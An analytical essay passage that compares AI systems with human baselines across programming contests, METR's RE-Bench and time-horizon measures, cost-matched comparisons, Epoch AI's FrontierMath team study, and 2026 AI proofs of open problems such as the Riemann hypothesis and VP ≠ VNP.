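In two better-known contests, the human baseline is students. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is for secondary-school students, and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) is for university teams. Their winners are exceptional, but finishing first in either contest does not show that a system can beat the best living programmers.

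At the 2025 IOI, OpenAI's system ranked behind only five of 330 human participants, up from around the middle of the field a year earlier. At the 2025 ICPC World Finals, OpenAI's models solved all twelve problems. GPT-5 solved eleven, and an experimental model solved the last. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved eleven (final scoreboard, ICPC, 2025). ICPC teams have three members who share one computer. OpenAI's models could run code but had no internet access, which Willison (2025) confirmed with an OpenAI researcher.

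*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026), from the chipmaker Nvidia, reports the first AI system to outscore the top human on an IOI problem set. The team ran the system during the olympiad, before the problems were public, and it scored 535.4 out of 600, against 498.27 for the best contestant. In five later runs with a simpler procedure, it averaged 521.7, but its lowest score was 495.0, just below the best contestant's.

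The system had the same two five-hour sessions as the students and the same limit of 50 submissions per problem. But to produce those submissions, it generated up to 1,800 candidate programs per problem on as many as 760 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The researchers used a compressed version of their model because it produced text 3.7 times as fast, although it scored lower on a single attempt (52.8% instead of 59.4% on the 2025 problems). They describe the result as a comparison under the same time and submission limits, "rather than an equal-resource comparison".

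Results from another Nvidia model show how much a score can depend on the number of attempts. On the 2025 IOI problems, where the gold medal threshold was 438.3 points, the model averaged about 223 with one program per problem in Ficek and colleagues' tests. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that the same model scored 439.28 with up to 2,000 generations and 507.66 with up to 5,000.

### How much of this is imitation

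AlphaCode, a 2022 DeepMind system, comes closest to testing what imitation can do in programming contests. It learned mainly from code written by people. For each problem, it generated a huge number of programs, filtered them, and grouped those that behaved alike before choosing which to submit. It placed near the median competitor. If those competitors resembled the people whose contest solutions it learned from, then imitation combined with heavy selection performed about as well as a typical demonstrator.

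OpenAI says it didn't train its later systems for particular contests, but they learned from much more than imitation. Reasoning models such as o3 also go through reinforcement learning. The 2025 defeat and the 2026 victories therefore don't show whether a system can surpass the best humans through imitation alone.

Ficek and colleagues do separate the contributions of different training stages, using a smaller model and the 2025 IOI problems.

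| Stage | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|
| Starting model, one attempt | 130 |
| After imitating another model's solutions | 280 |
| After reinforcement learning | 291 |
| With 50 submissions per problem and feedback on each round | 468 |

Imitation accounts for most of the improvement in single attempts, and reinforcement learning adds only 11 points. But the demonstrator was another AI model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote 1.2 million worked solutions for the smaller model to copy. The result shows that imitation can transfer a great deal of skill, but it does not test any limit set by human demonstrators.

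The 2025 IOI problems allow an unusually direct comparison between an imitator and its demonstrator. DeepSeek's model scored 55.3% on single attempts, and a smaller model that imitated it scored 46.7%. A larger Nvidia model that imitated a different teacher, GLM-5.2, scored 59.4%, against the teacher's 66.0%. Both imitators scored below their teachers, whereas exact imitation would have matched them.

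On another benchmark, LiveCodeBench Pro, the smaller model outscored its teacher after imitation alone, 70.7% to 69.5%. The difference may be noise, or it may be because some of the training examples showed DeepSeek's model improving an earlier solution, so the smaller model was copying work better than its teacher's first attempts.

The larger model's last stage of training was pure imitation of GLM-5.2, and it went on to beat the best human at the 2026 IOI. But Ficek and colleagues started from a version that had already been through reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, so an unknown share of its skill comes from rewards.

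## AI research tasks: experts given the same hours or the same budget

Each AtCoder final had one time limit, so it could not show who would have won a shorter or longer contest. In 2024, METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gave human experts and AI agents the same machine learning research tasks and compared their scores at several time budgets. An agent is a language model that works on its own, running commands and reacting to the results. The agents scored far higher than the experts at two hours and far lower at 32.

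### RE-Bench at two, eight and 32 hours

The experiment in *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) has seven tasks of the kind that engineers do at AI companies. One is to make a small program run as fast as possible on a graphics chip. Another is to predict from small experiments which settings would work best for a much larger training run. The researchers rescaled the scores so that the solution everyone starts from gets 0, a strong solution prepared in advance gets 1, and a better one can score above 1.

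METR recruited its experts from its staff's professional contacts, its own job applicants and graduate students. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. They improved on the starting solution in 82% of attempts and matched or beat the strong solution in 24%.

The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, both now very old. An agent could spend its hours on one long attempt or several short ones, and only the best of the short attempts counted. Human scores for more than eight hours were also based on the best attempt, so the 32-hour human score is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts.

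| Total time for each side | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | experts narrowly ahead |
| 32 hours | experts scored twice as high as the best agent |

When the time allowed rose from two hours to 32, the experts went from scoring a quarter as much as the agents to scoring twice as much. The experts' score therefore grew by a factor eight times as large as the agents' did.

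The agents started fast because they could write and test a solution over ten times as quickly as a person. They were much worse at building on what they had learned, so several short attempts often worked better for them than one long one. People spent much of the first two hours reading unfamiliar code and getting experiments to run, which helped them later.

In a July note, METR (2026) describes such comparisons with two curves, $s_A(x)$ for the score an agent reaches after spending $x$ and $s_H(x)$ for a human's. The agent's curve usually flattens sooner, and the note's author thinks this is still true of most tasks. If the agent starts ahead and the curves cross once, at a budget $x^*$ where

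$$s_A(x^*)=s_H(x^*),$$

then agents win every test with a smaller budget and people win every test with a larger one. In RE-Bench, $x^*$ was a little under eight hours.

Every human attempt lasted eight hours, so the two-hour human score shows where people stood a quarter of the way through. Someone who knew they had only two hours would probably have gone straight for a quick improvement, so the fourfold gap may be too large. The 32-hour human score is closer to a pooled score than to a matched expert's. One person working for 32 hours could have built on the first eight, or stayed stuck on a bad idea that three other people would have avoided.

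The agents' curve has probably changed more than the humans' since 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute measured how success changes as agents get a larger budget of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The Decoder reports that newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones. The gains were largest where an agent could check its own work, for example by running code. On a medical benchmark, every model levelled off within the standard budget. Agents can check their work on RE-Bench's tasks, so today's models would probably keep improving for much longer than the 2024 agents did.

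### Human time as a unit of measurement

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, instead uses people's completion times to measure the length of tasks. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on 148 tasks and estimated the times for 21 more. The tasks range from picking out a script file by its name, which takes three seconds, to projects that take many hours. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate is 50%.

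To calculate it, the researchers fit a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}}.$$

Here $p$ is the chance that the model completes a task, $t$ is the time the task takes people, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the horizon. The task length that a model completes 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than $h$.

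A model with a two-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take people two hours, and those times come only from people who succeeded, so the horizon does not mean that the model has beaten people at these tasks. The two hours are also the people's working time, not the model's. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and the calculation leaves out how long agents take. A model could therefore be much faster but less reliable than the people METR timed, and its horizon would not show either difference.

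The seven RE-Bench tasks are a partial exception. Kwa and colleagues count an agent as successful on one of them if it reaches the average score of experts who spent seven to nine hours on the task.

The difficulty of a task for AI does not rise evenly with the time it takes people. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

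### Who METR timed

METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity who averaged about five years of relevant experience. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents and asked them to finish as quickly as possible. But the professionals were new to each task, and METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor.

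Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors a small set of jobs from METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The agents' success rates were about what the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. If METR had timed maintainers throughout, a model with a one-hour time horizon might have had a horizon of 3 to 12 minutes instead, with the same successes and failures.

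The gap should be narrower for longer tasks. Someone who needs two days to learn a codebase will look very slow at a ten-minute fix, but two days hardly matter in a month-long project. Nobody has measured how quickly the gap closes, so the factor of 5 to 18 is a poor guide to time horizons of many hours.

Of the 558 human attempts METR timed on the longer tasks in Kwa and colleagues' data, 286 (51%) succeeded. METR rates a task's length by the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people finish in one hour and four hours, and two others give up after eight, the task counts as a two-hour task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, finds that taking failed attempts into account makes the tasks count as longer, which raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

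If people also fail about half the time, a 50% success rate may be close to human performance. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* therefore proposes another measure, the longest task on which a model is more reliable than the people METR timed. By this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with every 6.8 months by METR's usual measure over the same period.

But the result depends almost entirely on how good the humans were. With METR's human data as they stand, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon on this measure is 444 billion minutes, or over 800,000 years. If people with better incentives could do about twice as well on the longest tasks, it falls to 36 minutes. METR has played down its human success rates because the people it hired had little incentive to persist with long tasks. This is a sensible reason to distrust the 444 billion minutes, but it also means nobody knows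 how often a well-motivated expert would succeed.

### The November 2026 update

By 2026, METR's tasks were becoming too easy for AI models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) added harder tasks and found that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers, compared with a best horizon of about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that the horizon is currently doubling about every 3.6 months.

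Human timing data is sparse for tasks this long. For the suite that METR used before the update, Nguyen and Fithian count about four timed attempts on a typical task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead. These estimates were much more common among long tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more.

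Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would need 3,200 hours of specialists' work, more than the 2,529 hours that went into the entire original study. Half of those attempts might fail and give no completion time. Any suite with tasks longer than a working day will therefore have to rely heavily on estimates. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as "estimated to take humans far longer" than the original ones.

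In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, replacing METR's typical person with someone faster or slower, by about as much as individuals differ, changes horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same spread applies to the new tasks, the 27 hours could be anything from 12 to 62. The growth rate is much less sensitive, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, but this remains untested. If it did, those tasks look shorter than they should, and the true growth would be faster.

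At the current pace, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, even large differences between baselines translate into fairly short delays. A factor of 2.3 is about four months of progress. The factor of 5 to 18 between maintainers and contractors would be eight to 15 months, or less if the gap closes on longer tasks. The choice of comparison group can therefore heavily affect whether AI has surpassed humans, but AI that has passed one group can still pass the other within a year or so.

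Kinniment and colleagues also compare models with people directly, and find that models usually match or beat the skilled humans who tried METR's coding and optimisation tasks. Unlike the time horizon, this is a claim about surpassing people. It is also a large change from RE-Bench, where the experts were already ahead at eight hours. But the people in the comparison were skilled professionals new to the task, so the result does not show that models beat the best engineers, or an engineer who has worked on the code for years.

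The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Only the second result has a clear human baseline. METR's staff judged the test designs against an absolute standard, so to compare the models with people, we would need to know how many designs by contractors with the same brief would have passed.

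This difference matches how the systems learned. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is much harder to use for choosing a research direction, where nobody may know for months whether the choice was good. The models match or beat skilled people where they had rewards to learn from, and tend to fall short where they had to rely more on human examples. We would expect this pattern if the ceiling claim were true. But it is weak evidence for a ceiling on imitation, because judgement tasks could be harder to learn by any method, and the people in these tests were not the models' demonstrators.

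### Experts who use AI themselves

Engineers now routinely work with AI, which raises the question of what tools a matched expert should have. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which every participant had an AI model. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours of active work to make the same training script run faster.

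As with the AtCoder contestants, the groups can be compared by the time they take to reach the same result. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The eight hours include only active human time.

The pilot did not test people without AI or AI without people, so it cannot show which performs better. It does show that "an expert with eight hours" has become an unstable baseline, because the same person's results in the same hours now depend on the year of the model they use. An AI that beats unaided experts could still lose to experts using an older AI, and it would be odd to call it better than people at research if people never do that research unaided.

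### Matching by cost

The agents in RE-Bench cost much less than the experts. Since the experts were only narrowly ahead at eight hours, the agents might well have won at that point if both sides had been given the same money instead of the same time. If an hour of an agent's work costs $c_A$ and an hour of a person's costs $c_H$, a budget of $B$ dollars changes the comparison to

$$s_A\!\left(\frac{B}{c_A}\right)\quad\text{against}\quad s_H\!\left(\frac{B}{c_H}\right).$$

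A cheap agent gets many more hours this way, though extra hours are worth little once its curve has flattened.

Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses METR's data to estimate what agents cost for each hour a person would need to do the same task. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on tasks that take people 45 minutes, and $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks that take an hour and a half, the longest it could complete with a 50% success rate. The price of one attempt is the hourly rate multiplied by the time the task takes a person. The table compares these prices with the cost of hiring a person at $100 an hour.

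| Agent and task | One attempt by the agent | The person's pay | Attempts that the pay would buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 45 minutes | $10 | $75 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, 2 hours | $240 | $200 | 0.8 |
| o3, 1.5 hours | $525 | $150 | 0.3 |

At 45 minutes, the person's pay buys GPT-5 seven full attempts. At two hours, it doesn't buy even one.

Seven attempts may raise the model's success rate on 45-minute tasks only from 50% to about 66%. METR reports that on tasks near GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third, and is inconsistent on the rest. The 66% estimate assumes that 45-minute tasks follow the same pattern and that the model succeeds half the time on the inconsistent third. If each attempt instead had an independent 50% chance on every task, at least one of the seven would succeed more than 99% of the time. A good engineer's success rate on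 such short tasks could still be higher than 66%.

A client could let GPT-5 try the 45-minute task once and pay a person only if it fails. If failures are easy to spot, this costs $10 plus half of $75 on average, or about $47 instead of $75. For the two-hour task, the same plan costs $240 plus half of $200, or $340, compared with $200 for hiring the person straight away.

A more expensive expert also makes the model look better, even if the expert is no faster or more reliable than the person on $100 an hour. Two hours from a specialist who charges $300 an hour cost $600, which buys two and a half attempts by GPT-5. Trying the model first would then cost $540 on average, a saving of $60.

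These are prices for 2025 models, and the cost of a given level of ability has fallen quickly since. Ord's figures also describe models near the limit of their abilities, where extra spending helps least. At its cheapest, Grok 4 cost $0.40 an hour. One reanalysis of METR's data found that horizons still doubled about every three months when agents could spend at most 1/32 of what a person would cost. High spending therefore does not explain most of the growth in horizons.

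Agents still become more expensive relative to people as tasks get longer. According to The Decoder, AISI found that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. A task that takes a 40-hour week therefore needs about a thousand times as many tokens as an hour-long task, though it takes a person only 40 times as long. Taking a million tokens for the hour and a billion for the week as round figures, an agent costs less than a person paid $100 an hour on the hour-long task if tokens cost less than $100 per million. On the week-long task, tokens would have to cost less than $4 per million.

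## Mathematics: average teams, pooled teams and problems nobody had solved

METR compared models with experts who worked alone. Epoch AI instead put people into teams to get a human baseline for FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics problems. It reported both the average team's score and the share of problems that at least one team solved. In 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini scored between the two. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved certain famous open problems that nobody had solved before. The human baseline there was a much larger pool, everyone who had ever worked on those problems.

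### Eight teams at MIT

About forty people, a fairly even mix of exceptional undergraduates and subject specialists, took part in Epoch AI's competition at MIT. They formed eight teams of four or five, and each team had 4.5 hours for the same 23 problems. The teams could search the internet and write code but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. o4-mini attempted each problem once.

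| Solver | Problems solved, out of 23 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| Strongest teams | 6 | 26% |
| At least one team | 8 | 35% |

With five correct answers, o4-mini scored above the average team, below the strongest teams and well below all eight teams combined. Its lead over the average team was less than one problem, which means little on so small a set, and Epoch AI treats the two as roughly equal. The gap to the combined teams is more informative, because o4-mini solved no problem that all eight had missed. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems, so pooling the two models would not have raised the score.

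Pooling gave people eight attempts at each problem, while the model had one. If each team had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, at least one team would solve about 81% of them ($1-0.81^8$). Together, the teams solved only 35% because they mostly solved the same problems. They gave about 35 correct answers to only eight problems, so on average more than four teams solved each one.

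Pooling the teams' results also made up for gaps in their knowledge. Sixteen of the problems came from topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and no team had experts in all four fields. The 19% average therefore understates what a team with all four kinds of expert could do, and the pooled 35% probably overstates it. Epoch AI estimates that a fair figure for this competition is between 20% and 30%, a range that includes the model's 22%.

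The forty participants also mostly lived around Boston and were not the world's best mathematicians. Each team had only 4.5 hours, or about 50 minutes of one person's work per problem. The model took 5 to 20 minutes per problem, but Epoch AI thinks people might have improved substantially with more time.

### How reweighting changes the human score

The competition had a different mix of difficulty from FrontierMath as a whole. About 70% of its problems were at research level, against 40% of the full benchmark. Epoch AI therefore recalculated the scores as

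$$0.2\,p_1+0.4\,p_2+0.4\,p_3,$$

where $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the shares solved at undergraduate, graduate and research level. This raised the average team from 19% to about 30% and the pool from 35% to 52%.

The new range looks more relevant to the full benchmark, but it depends on very few problems. Epoch AI's percentages imply that the competition had four undergraduate problems, three graduate ones and 16 at research level. After reweighting, each graduate problem is worth 13 points and each research problem 2.5. If one team had solved a graduate problem that all the others missed, the pooled score would have risen from 52% to 65%.

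The same arithmetic suggests that the pool led o4-mini only because it solved three more undergraduate problems. o4-mini solved five problems, and its reweighted score of about 37% is possible only if they were one undergraduate, two graduate and two research problems. The pool's 52% similarly implies four undergraduate, two graduate and two research problems. If so, the model solved every graduate and research problem that any team solved.

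Epoch AI doubts the adjustment too, because o4-mini scored 19% on the full benchmark, about half of its reweighted 37%. If reweighting inflated the human scores by the same factor, people would score between 15% and 27% on the full benchmark. Their true score could be even lower, because Epoch AI chose the competition problems to suit the participants' knowledge. Models' broader knowledge would give them a larger advantage on the full benchmark.

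### A baseline of everything mathematicians have done

Mathematicians' pooled score on an open problem is zero, so any correct solution beats it. In one way, this is the strongest possible human baseline, because it includes the best living experts and their predecessors, who could use any tool and take as long as they liked.

A list of open problems includes only those that people have failed to solve so far. Mathematicians solve open problems every year, and each one they solve leaves the list. A human score of zero on the remaining problems therefore does not mean that people would solve none of them in the next year, or that they could never solve them.

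AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches for better solutions by writing and testing programs. Researchers tried it on 67 problems, using the best known results as the baseline. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that it slightly improved on the human record for 23 problems, equalled it for 36 and fell short on the remaining eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the researchers, thought that an expert in the relevant area might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. A system can therefore set a new record with a result that human experts could have reached.

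OpenAI ran a larger test of an internal model and released the results on 6 October 2026. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model attempted about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372. OpenAI counts 63% of these results as full solutions, which is about 234 problems, or 6% of those attempted. It says the model solved special cases of another 27%. The model made no reported progress on roughly nine in ten of the problems it attempted, so its score on those is zero, the same as the human score.

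Only 21% of the 372 results are counterexamples, which a computer can sometimes find by checking a huge number of cases. Most of the others prove or disprove a general statement. About 42% of all the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the 372 and repaired 14.

### Three problems that had been open for decades

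| Problem | Posed | Proof released | System | Form of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | 6 October 2026 | internal OpenAI model | paper and Lean proof |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | 20 November 2026 | Claude, guided by a mathematician | Lean proof only |
| VP ≠ VNP | 1979 | 23 November 2026 | internal Claude model, then an OpenAI system | papers and Lean proofs |

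The Unique Games Conjecture is about puzzles in which every rule links two unknowns, and the value of one fixes the value of the other. If some solution obeys all the rules, it is easy to find by trying a value for one unknown and following the rules from there. The conjecture is that the puzzle becomes extremely hard once a few rules may fail. If it is true, no fast method can always distinguish puzzles where 99% of the rules can hold together from puzzles where at most 1% can, unless P = NP, meaning that every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the problem as hard even for someone who will settle for a poor approximation. In *The Mathocalypse*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains that the conjecture also implies a limit for a whole range of other optimisation problems,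 where no fast program can give even slightly better approximations than a standard method does.

VP ≠ VNP concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the permanent and the determinant. Both multiply together one number from each row and column, for every possible choice. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. In *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, Gil (2026) calculates a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450 for a three-by-three table of the numbers 1 to 9. Determinants can be computed quickly using only addition and multiplication, but Leslie Valiant conjectured that permanents cannot.

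Anthropic's proof shows that a calculation of this kind for an $n\times n$ table needs at least

$$2^{c(\log n)^{4/3}}$$

steps for some constant $c>0$ once $n$ is large. A polynomial such as $n^k$ equals $2^{k\log n}$, and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually outgrows any fixed multiple of $\log n$, so no polynomial number of steps is enough. OpenAI's proof, released later the same day, has 5/4 in place of 4/3. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Lance Fortnow calls it "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". Ordinary programs can do more than add and multiply, so the result does not settle whether P = NP.

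The Riemann hypothesis gives a precise limit on how irregular the prime numbers can be. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any number $x$, and if the hypothesis is true, the error is never much larger than $\sqrt x$. There are about 38 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate there would be off by at most about 1.1 million.

AI systems beat the human record on this hypothesis twice before they proved it. The hypothesis can also be stated as the claim that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, lie on one line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% do. Anthropic reports that an unreleased version of Claude raised this to 67.2% after a staff member asked it to attempt the full hypothesis. OpenAI's October release then included a proof that no zero lies further than a certain distance from the line. This limits the error to roughly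 $x^{7/8}$, which is still 32 billion when $x$ is a trillion, nearly as many as there are primes below a trillion. The full proof came six weeks later.

### Seventeen million lines and no paper

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the Riemann proof as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Specialists had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is in Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the proof, which guards against a bug in any one of them.

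Michael Rubinstein ran his own checks at the University of Waterloo and reported them in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A second, independently written checker went through all 1,484,729 declarations the result depends on and found no errors. The proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

These checks establish that the hypothesis is true, but people also want a proof to explain why. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein's working guide has 265 pages, but it reduces the problem to thirteen statements without proving them. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Scott Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to need years to work out the ideas for themselves. Claude has therefore helped prove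 something that no mathematician had proved, but its proof is harder to read than a typical journal article.

The VP ≠ VNP proof is easier to study. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 70-page paper with about 73,000 lines of Lean. But even a short paper can differ from the proof the computer checked. Torres summarises a study that found such a mismatch in another OpenAI result, on the equations of fluid flow, where the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. A reader who judges the Lean proof's originality from the paper may therefore be judging a different argument.

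### Old methods and new constructions

Silver and Sutton argued in 2025 that existing human data cannot contain new theorems. If the 2026 proofs only combine published methods, the data contained more than Silver and Sutton allowed for, but if the proofs needed new ideas, those ideas may have come from something other than the data.

Both VP ≠ VNP proofs appear to rely heavily on an old idea. They compress the calculation and then finish with diagonalisation, which means building an object that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls this "the oldest trick in the book". Neither proof uses Ketan Mulmuley's Geometric Complexity Theory, a research programme built partly to attack this problem. Two companies' systems arrived at similar arguments, which suggests that the approach could be derived from the published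 literature, although no person had found it.

OpenAI's October result on the zeros also seems to rely heavily on known methods. As Leech and colleagues note, its paper presents combining two existing methods as its main contribution, though it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. One reader they quote saw little originality in it. But the number theorist Frank Calegari said that no one had imagined proving such a strong result without also proving the whole Riemann hypothesis.

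The Unique Games proof looks much less like recombination. Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson, has worked on the conjecture for as long as he has known her, and few people are better placed to notice a borrowed construction. She texted him that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". Proofs in this area use codes to write a value as a long string of symbols, so that checking a few positions can reveal whether the string is valid. Moshkovitz did not recognise the new code as either of two familiar ones, the long code and the short code. But she wrote this on the evening of the release, about a paper she found impossible to read without AI help, so a closer match could still turn up in the literature. She also thinks there may be a proof using another code that she finds more natural.

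Experts have had more time with an AI proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for yes-or-no questions, a quantum computer has no very large advantage over an ordinary one on most inputs, measured by how often each must consult the input. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, divide the proof into four steps. On their account, each step resembles earlier work, though nobody had put the pieces together. They relate one step to an existing lemma and compare another with a conjecture that two people had already published.

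The line between recombination and novelty is blurry because every theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept. In that sense, human data already contained the Unique Games proof. But new results differ in how much work it takes to derive them from published ones. Cunningham's example with the flipped signs needs a few lines of algebra, while the Riemann proof needed 17 million lines of code. Silver and Sutton's claim makes more sense if it means that predicting human text doesn't teach a model to do that much work.

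### What earlier human work contributed

In a Quanta Magazine report summarised by Torres, a number theorist says the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Rubinstein's guide lists the published results the proof uses. The mathematicians behind those results deserve credit, but the proof's reliance on them doesn't lower the human baseline, because a person who proved the hypothesis would have relied on much of the same work.

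Help from a person during the search matters more. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports Alpöge's account that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. In the report that Torres summarises, Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine contrasts Alpöge's months of work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof thus shows that an expert with a model surpassed all earlier mathematicians, but it is weaker evidence that the model could have done so alone.

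Unpublished human work would be a bigger problem for the comparison. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours circulated among mathematicians about the origins of OpenAI's proof on fluid flow, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations. If a model received a decisive idea that people had not yet published, its proof would surpass the published record but not what people already knew.

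The published record can lag behind what researchers know. On 11 September 2026, Dor Minzer of MIT, a leading expert on the Unique Games Conjecture, heard that OpenAI might have a proof. According to Quanta Magazine, three computer scientists then rushed to publish their own milestone result. Human knowledge of the problem was therefore somewhat ahead of the literature when OpenAI's model produced its proof.

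Poor citations make these comparisons harder to judge. Moshkovitz found the references in the Unique Games paper often irrelevant and confusing. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better citations and exposition in future releases. Credit also matters personally to the people whose work the models build on. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen (2026) describes mixed feelings on seeing an AI result on a problem he had spent a couple of years on as a graduate student, which had led to some of his proudest work.

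### Three hours of computing against years of work

OpenAI says the average October result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Leech and colleagues convert this very roughly into $100 to $1,000. By that estimate, the average result cost less than a mathematician's weekly salary.

This average leaves out the problems on which the model made no progress. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, all 4,000 would have cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,700 to $17,000 for each full solution. At the $100 an hour used earlier for engineers, that would pay for 17 to 170 hours of a person's work. Few mathematicians could expect to settle a well-known open problem in a month, so the model would probably do better than they would for the same money, even counting its failures.

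Individual results also vary widely around the average. The October proof about the zeros did not come from OpenAI's standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours. None of these figures includes the cost of training the model.

Counting human effort raises the opposite difficulty, because comparing three hours of computing with 24 years of work on Unique Games or 167 years on the Riemann hypothesis counts much more than failed proofs. In those years people also posed the conjectures, worked out what would follow from them and developed the methods that the models learned. Alpöge and Claude, working in 2026, could draw on mathematics that Riemann did not have in 1859. A fairer comparison would give a strong team of mathematicians the same literature and measure how long they took from now.

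### Experts who have the same models

Such a team would now use AI. On the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues posted a faster method for finding the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. For decades, computer scientists had wanted a method this fast that didn't use random choices. Aaronson quotes the researchers as crediting the main ideas entirely to GPT-6.2 Astra, a model OpenAI had already released to the public. The researchers checked, simplified and clarified the argument.

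In this case, the experts seem to have improved the presentation more than the mathematics. Alpöge's guidance may explain the success with the Riemann hypothesis. Claude's earlier attempt at the full hypothesis had failed, but Alpöge succeeded after working with Claude for months. This is weak evidence for the value of guidance, since he may have used a stronger version of the model. A better test would give one group of experts and the same model working alone equal budgets and the same list of open problems.

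Experts also find mistakes faster with AI. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Alessandro Masullo, who had written it without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil wrote that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

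Whether experts using AI are the right baseline depends on the question. A university deciding whether to employ mathematicians should compare a model working alone with mathematicians who use it. But that comparison can't test whether the model is limited to human-level performance, because the mathematicians would be using the same model. If both scored the same, both could still be far above anything people had achieved unaided.

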